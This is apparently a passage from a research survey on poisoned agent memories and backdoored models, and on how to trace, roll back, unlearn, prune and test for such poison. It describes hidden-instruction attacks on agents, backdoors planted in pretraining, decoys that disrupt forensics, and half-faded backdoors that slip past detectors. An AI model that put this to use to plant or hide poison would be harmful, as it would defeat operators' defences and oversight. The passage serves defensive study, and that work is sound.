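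The attack works only if the agent follows the hidden instruction. Three other models resisted it, so SED had nothing to learn from. But even without an attack, SED sometimes classified legitimate tasks as harmful, such as adding a colleague or summarising a restricted channel for someone allowed to read it. These mistakes can produce the same kind of rule, so a self-updating defence can be poisoned without an attacker.

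### What remains after deleting a note

A defender can read and delete a suspicious memory, unlike a pattern in a network's weights, but other versions of the memory may remain. In one test in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 further memories from 2,795 messages. Deleting an original message doesn't delete the memories written from it, and backups may keep both. One version of Mem0 copied the text of deleted memories into a history table.

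*MEMOREPAIR* (2026) points out that saved procedures and cached answers can also survive the removal of their source. To find them all, the operator needs a record of which notes were derived from which others. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) says that summaries often destroy this record. In Motwani's test without source labels, between 67% and 93% of the saved poison remained after the operator withdrew the documents it came from. With labels, none remained, though Motwani didn't measure how many good notes were removed with it.

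Chen and colleagues gave poisoned agents a general clean-up request that didn't identify the poison. The agents removed the poison in 86% of cases, but they removed it and kept all the good notes they were supposed to keep in only 56%. The rate of such complete repairs ranged from 21% to 93% across 24 combinations of model, memory system and agent program. No memory system was easy to repair with every agent program. A-MEM did best on OpenClaw, at 88% to 93%, but its rate on Hermes was only 21% to 49%.

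Even deleting every false note from an agent's memory may not correct its later answers. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) gives an example in which three notes recorded the same false observation, as raw evidence, a derived fact and a short answer. Deleting all three didn't restore the right answer. The system had to repeat the earlier steps with correct information and write new notes.

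Deletion also can't undo a payment or an email that the agent has already sent. If a developer has trained another model on the agent's session records, as in the experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the harmful behaviour may already be in that model's weights.

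## Removing poison after it is found: rollback, retraining, unlearning and pruning

In the early 2020s, researchers generally treated retraining without the bad data as the surest way to remove its influence from a model, and judged methods that needed less computation by how closely their results matched a retrained model. Retraining works if the operator knows exactly which data are bad, but an operator who has just discovered an attack usually knows much less. They may have one misclassified picture and millions of training examples that could include the cause, while customers are still using the model.

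### Tracing an attack to its source

*Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for tracing a single misclassification to the training data behind it. The operator supplies the input, the model's wrong answer, the model and all its training data, but doesn't need to know the type of attack.

The method repeatedly sets aside innocent data. For each training example, it estimates how the weights of the final layer would change if the model had learned nothing from that example. It then splits the data into two groups with different effects on the weights. To test a group, it fine-tunes the model to treat every category as equally likely for that group's examples, while training on the rest as usual. If the model is at least as confident in the attacker's answer as before, the method sets the group aside as innocent. It then splits and tests what remains, until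 removing anything more would weaken the attack.

Unlearning the poisoned group can have a very different effect from unlearning a clean one. In a test with a yellow square as the trigger, the probability of the attacker's answer, calculated from average losses, was about 91% before unlearning. It rose to 98% after unlearning a clean group and fell to 0.1% after unlearning the poisoned one.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the examples the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours on one graphics processor. An attacker can add harmless decoys to disrupt the grouping. In one face-recognition test, 10,000 decoys lowered the share of flagged examples that were poisoned from 99.8% to 94.1%, but they also reduced the attack's success rate to 21%.

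To find out who sent the poison, the operator also needs a record of where each example came from and when it arrived. In federated learning, the server has no training examples to inspect, so *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia et al., 2025) presents a method that instead traces a misclassified input to the malicious participants.

Shan and colleagues tested models trained on one fixed dataset. Applying their method to a model that has been learning for years would require every batch the model ever trained on. The method also explains only the failure that the operator observed, so a second, unrelated backdoor could remain.

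### Going back to an earlier copy

Suppose an operator finds poison in a model after update 60 and uses the records to trace its entry to update 40. They can restore checkpoint 39, the copy of the weights saved after update 39, and repeat the 21 updates from 40 to 60 without the poison. Apart from random variation, the result should be the model they would have had without the attack.

To do this, the operator needs the checkpoint, the data for all 21 updates in their original order, and the training settings. They may also have to choose some of the data again. An anomaly detector trains only on what it accepts, so from update 41 on, the poisoned detector may have rejected good data and accepted bad data. The problem is harder for a coding assistant that learns from its users' reactions, because the users were reacting to the poisoned model and the operator cannot collect the reactions they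 would have had to a clean one.

An operator who knows the trigger can date the attack by testing the trigger on saved checkpoints. A jump from 1% success at checkpoint 39 to 95% at checkpoint 40 would be strong evidence that the poison entered between them. But poison can enter before it has any visible effect. The agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining rarely worked until later fine-tuning taught the model to act as an agent.

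An operator who is unsure when the poisoning began has to weigh the work of repeating more updates against the risk of restoring a poisoned copy. The table illustrates this tradeoff with invented probabilities.

| Checkpoint restored | Updates to repeat | Chance that the poison entered earlier |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 21 | 30% |
| 29 | 31 | 5% |
| 9 | 51 | 1% |

Rolling back to an earlier version of the model doesn't help if the operator then retrains on the same unidentified poison, so they still have to check the data for every update they repeat.

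If the operator no longer has the data for updates 41 to 60, restoring checkpoint 39 also discards everything legitimate that the model learned from them. This might be acceptable for a spam filter, which will soon receive new mail, but not for a classifier that learned ten new categories in those updates. An operator who kept only the last few batches could restore checkpoint 39 and train on those, but the model would lose anything that appeared only in the missing batches.

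Another idea is to save the change each update makes to the weights and subtract the poisoned change later. This can overcorrect, because later clean updates may have already undone most of the poisoned change. Suppose a model has one weight, and each update keeps 90% of the old weight and adds 10% of the new data's value. The weight starts at 0, and a poisoned value of 10 moves it to 1. After 20 clean updates with a value of 0, it is back down to 0.12. Subtracting the recorded change of 1 would move it to −0.88, much further from the correct value of 0 than it was before.

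A method called Amnesiac subtracts saved changes from the model and then briefly retrains it to repair the damage. The *MUBox* benchmark (Li, Thuraisingham and Wei, 2025) tested it on a photo classifier. In two tests that removed 1,000 ordinary training images, accuracy fell from 93% to 69%.

### Why retraining can bring the attack back

A developer could pay to retrain a language model from scratch and still have the backdoor if some poisoned documents remain in the data. For example, if an attacker put 2,500 poisoned documents into the pretraining data and the developer finds and removes 90% of them, 250 remain. That was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

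Those experiments tested only a simple behaviour soon after the poisoning ended, so 250 documents may not be enough in every model. The poisoned documents that remain also aren't a random sample. A detector might have missed them because they contribute little to the attack, or because the attacker disguised them especially well. Shan and colleagues found some evidence for the first explanation in a face-recognition test. Leaving out the poisoned pictures that their method had missed lowered attack success by only 0.08%, while leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned pictures lowered it by 1.02%.

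*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) defines corrective unlearning as removing the harm done by manipulated data when the developer has identified only some of it. In the paper's main poisoning test on small photos, 500 of 50,000 images had a patch of white pixels and a false label. Retraining did not remove the backdoor even when the developer knew 80% of the poisoned images. The 100 unidentified images were 0.2% of the data, the size of an entire attack in another of the paper's tests.

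A retrained model is therefore a poor standard for judging other methods when some of the poison has not been found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) makes the same point and notes that unlearning gets harder when a smaller share of the data to be removed is identified.

### Unlearning when all the poison is known

Cao and Yang introduced the term "machine unlearning" in 2015, with both privacy and security in mind. Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld write in *Hard to Forget* (2022) that Cao and Yang's definition required unlearning to produce exactly the model that retraining on the remaining data would produce.

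Some simple models can meet this standard with little computation. A word's score in the SpamBayes filter depends only on how many messages contain it, so an operator who has identified the 101 attack messages can subtract them from the counts. The filter is then the same as if those messages had never arrived.

An operator can prepare a neural network for exact unlearning with a method called SISA, which divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. It also saves checkpoints during training. If the poison is in one of ten shards, the operator restores that shard's model to a checkpoint from before the poison and retrains it from there. But 250 poisoned documents scattered at random would almost certainly affect all ten shards. Dividing the data by date, as in temporal aggregation, should work better against a short poisoning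 campaign. Training each model on less data also lowers accuracy. In *MUBox*, the SISA models together reached 84% accuracy before any unlearning, compared with 93% for a single model trained on all the data.

Most later methods are approximate. They edit the trained model to try to get close to the retrained one with a fraction of the computation. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that these methods often fail to remove poison, although many researchers had expected them to remove both poison and private data. The team tested eight methods on a photo classifier and on GPT-2 trained to judge film reviews. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and could use up to 10% of the computation of the original training.

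No method removed every kind of attack. In one test, 1,250 poisoned images reduced the photo classifier's overall accuracy to 70%. Training it for ten more passes over the clean data raised accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% that retraining achieved. But this extra training typically failed when the attacker wanted the model to misclassify one particular picture. Some of the other methods reduced the classifier's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

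Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations for why poison is hard to undo. Poison may shift the weights further than the same number of ordinary examples would, so reversing the shift takes more training than the budget allows. The shift may also be nearly at right angles to the gradients from clean data, in which case, to a first-order approximation, clean training does almost nothing to reverse it. They confirmed both patterns in much simpler models, so the explanations are plausible for deep networks but not established.

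*MUBox* reports more encouraging results. It added a patch and a false label to 5,000 of 50,000 training photos, then gave each unlearning method the full list of altered photos. All but five of the methods tested on this backdoor largely removed it with little loss of accuracy. One of those five made the classifier put almost every picture in the attacker's category.

The kind of attack probably explains much of the disagreement. The patch was easy to see and came with false labels, while Pawelczyk and colleagues' attack on particular pictures used faint changes and left the labels correct. *MUBox* also found that success against one attack doesn't predict success against another. Two methods among the best at undoing swapped labels failed to remove the patch backdoor.

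### Unlearning when only some of the poison is known

Goel and colleagues found one method, Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), that could remove a backdoor when the developer knew only a tenth of the poisoned images. SSD shrinks the weights that matter far more to the known poison than to the training data as a whole. Because SSD doesn't retrain the model, the model can't relearn the backdoor from the unidentified poison.

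Let $P_i$ be the importance of weight $i$ to the known poison and $I_i$ its average importance across all the training data. If $P_i$ is more than $\alpha$ times $I_i$, SSD multiplies the weight by

$$\beta=\min\left(\frac{\lambda I_i}{P_i},\,1\right)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ control how aggressive the method is. Take $\alpha=10$ and $\lambda=1$. A weight with $P_i=50$ and $I_i=2$ shrinks to 4% of its value. The unidentified poison is still part of the data used to calculate $I_i$, but it is such a small share that it hardly affects the average.

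SSD easily goes wrong when it underestimates a weight's ordinary importance. Suppose the true values are $P_i=0.5$ and $I_i=1$, so the weight should stay as it is. If SSD estimates $I_i$ as 0.01, it shrinks the weight to 2% of its value and damages the model. Goel and colleagues saw a significant loss of accuracy. SSD also failed completely in a different test, in which half of the images in two categories had their labels swapped.

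Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup, who also developed SSD, set out to reduce this damage in *Potion* (2024). Their new version of SSD calculates importance in a way that produces fewer extreme values. It also chooses the strength of unlearning automatically, using the model's accuracy on the known poison as a guide to the undiscovered poison, and then unlearns slightly more strongly to be safe.

The tests of Potion used two sets of small photos, with 0.2%, 1% or 2% of the images poisoned. The developer knew of between one and all of the poisoned images. On average, Potion corrected 93.7% of the poison, meaning the model classified pictures with the trigger correctly again. SSD corrected 83.4% and full retraining 40.7%. Potion reduced accuracy by 1.4% on average, compared with 5.7% for SSD, which sometimes reduced it by as much as 20%. These are averages over many settings, so they don't guarantee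 a good result for any one model. Potion also relies on the same principle as SSD, so it may not help with mislabelled categories either.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tried to find the rest of the poison. Like Shan and colleagues, they started from one input on which the attack worked. They estimated each training example's influence on the model's answer, then altered the input, for example by blurring or rotating it, and gave it a random label. This sharply reduced the influence of poisoned examples, while the influence of most clean examples changed little or in no consistent direction.

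Some clean examples also show a drop by chance, so the method repeats the test with several changes and flags only examples whose influence drops nearly every time. Suppose a clean image has a 30% chance of a large drop in each test, independently of the other tests. If the method flagged only images with a large drop in every test, five tests would wrongly flag about 121 of 49,875 clean images, and ten would probably flag none.

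The researchers tested *Δ-Influence* against three attacks on three image datasets, compared it with five other detectors, and combined it with five unlearning methods. They report that it led to the best unlearning in every setting. Retraining still worked well when the list of suspected images included clean ones, while SSD could greatly reduce the model's accuracy. An operator with an unreliable list may therefore do better to remove too many examples and retrain, if they still have the data and can afford it.

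### Attacks that make unlearning expensive

An attacker can also design poison to be slow to remove. Marchant and colleagues attacked an unlearning method that comes with a mathematical guarantee and works on simple classifiers. The method quickly corrects the weights for each deleted example and tracks an upper bound on the accumulated error. When the bound becomes too high for the guarantee to hold, the method retrains the classifier from scratch, which takes about 1,000 times as long as a correction.

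The attacker makes small changes to their own data so that deleting them adds as much as possible to that error. They then ask the operator to delete their data, which privacy laws may entitle them to do. In a test with handwritten digits, the classifier could normally process 132 deletions before it needed retraining, but only 8 with the attacker's data. If a correction takes 1 unit of work and retraining takes 1,000, the average work per deletion rises from about 9 units to about 110. The attack left accuracy almost unchanged, so the operator would have had little reason to suspect anything before the requests arrived.

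Across four datasets, the attack cut the number of deletions between retrainings by 67% to 94%. It worked about as well when the attacker had similar data instead of the operator's own. Methods with a fixed running time avoid this problem, but Marchant and colleagues warn that poisoned data might prevent them from deleting everything properly.

### Cutting out suspect units

Fine-pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, doesn't need the poisoned data. The defender runs clean examples through the network, removes the units that respond least, and fine-tunes the rest to recover lost accuracy. Shan and colleagues point out that this assumes clean data don't activate the units that carry the backdoor.

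Only some of the backdoors in earlier sections fit this assumption. The robot backdoor in *ATAAT* uses weights that are otherwise almost idle, so pruning might well remove it. Guo and colleagues built theirs into the units that matter most to a task, so removing those units would damage the model's performance on that task.

Pruning is especially risky in a model that learns one task after another. Guo and colleagues found that different tasks can rely on mostly different units. If the defender has clean data only for the current task, the units that older tasks rely on may look idle, and the defender may prune them.

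Repeated pruning also uses up capacity that the model needs for future learning. If an operator prunes 5% of the remaining units every three months, only 36% are left after five years. Resetting the suspect units to small random values instead would preserve the capacity but erase any knowledge they held. Pruning makes more sense when there is evidence of an attack than as a routine precaution.

### Why detectors miss half-faded backdoors

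Training on clean data can weaken a backdoor enough to hide it from detectors without making it harmless. Neural Cleanse flags a category only if an unusually small change to pictures makes the classifier put nearly all of them in that category, so it can miss a weakened backdoor that needs a larger change.

Suppose the nine clean categories in a classifier need changes to between 80 and 120 pixels, and a fresh backdoor works with 12. That is 6.8 median absolute deviations below the median, well past the detector's usual limit of about 3. After some clean training, the 12-pixel trigger works on only 60% of pictures. The detector has to keep adding to it until it works on nearly all of them, and may end up with a change of 70 pixels. That is only 2.2 median deviations below the median, so the category no longer stands out. The attacker can still use the original trigger and succeed more than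 half the time. (These numbers are invented, but they suggest why Neural Cleanse missed the partly faded backdoors in drifting image classifiers.)

Making the detector accept less reliable triggers can cause false alarms. It may be better to run it on older checkpoints, since a backdoor that has half faded by update 60 may have been at full strength at update 40. This will still miss some backdoors. In tests by Shan and colleagues, Neural Cleanse failed to detect the backdoor even in freshly poisoned models when the trigger was a real pair of glasses.

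### Testing that the attack is gone

If the operator knows the trigger, the most direct test is to add it to many new inputs and compare the repaired model with one that was never trained on the poison, such as a checkpoint from before the attack. The comparison is needed because the attack's measured success rate can be above zero even for a clean model. In *MUBox*, a model retrained without the poison still put about 10% of the pictures with the trigger in the attacker's category, because a tenth of the test pictures belonged in that category.

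The number of tests also matters. If an attack fails 300 times in a row on independent inputs, its true success rate is probably below 1%. Twenty failures in a row are much weaker evidence, since a backdoor that works 10% of the time has about a 12% chance of failing all 20 tests.

A backdoor can be close to working even when its success rate is low. A model might give the correct answer a probability of 60% and the attacker's answer 40%, while a clean model would give the attacker's answer 1%. The attack fails on that input, but a small change in the weights could make it succeed. The operator should compare the probabilities as well as the final answers.

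Privacy tests are a poor substitute for these checks. They are usually designed to detect from a model's outputs whether it trained on a particular example. Pawelczyk and colleagues found that most unlearning methods did well on a standard test of this kind, even though traces of the poison remained. They detected the traces by adding a faint random pattern to each of a set of training examples and recording the patterns. After unlearning, the model still responded differently to those patterns than to new random ones.

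An operator can use the same idea to test a removal method before any real attack. They plant harmless poison in a copy of the model, confirm that it has an effect, run the removal method, and measure the effect again. Since results vary so much between attacks, the operator should try several kinds of poison.

To check whether later training could revive the attack, the operator can run a copy of the repaired model through its next few planned updates and test the trigger after each one. A single test straight after removal could be misleading, because the backdoor that Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted in a photo classifier weakened soon after the attack and then recovered without any new poison. The trial should use the same replay store as the real system, in case that store still holds poison.

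A harsher test is to fine-tune isolated copies of the repaired model and a clean model on a few examples of the attack. If the repaired model learns the backdoor from 10 examples and the clean model needs 100, the removal probably suppressed the backdoor without erasing it. The operator can then try a different removal method or go back to an earlier checkpoint before putting the model back into use.
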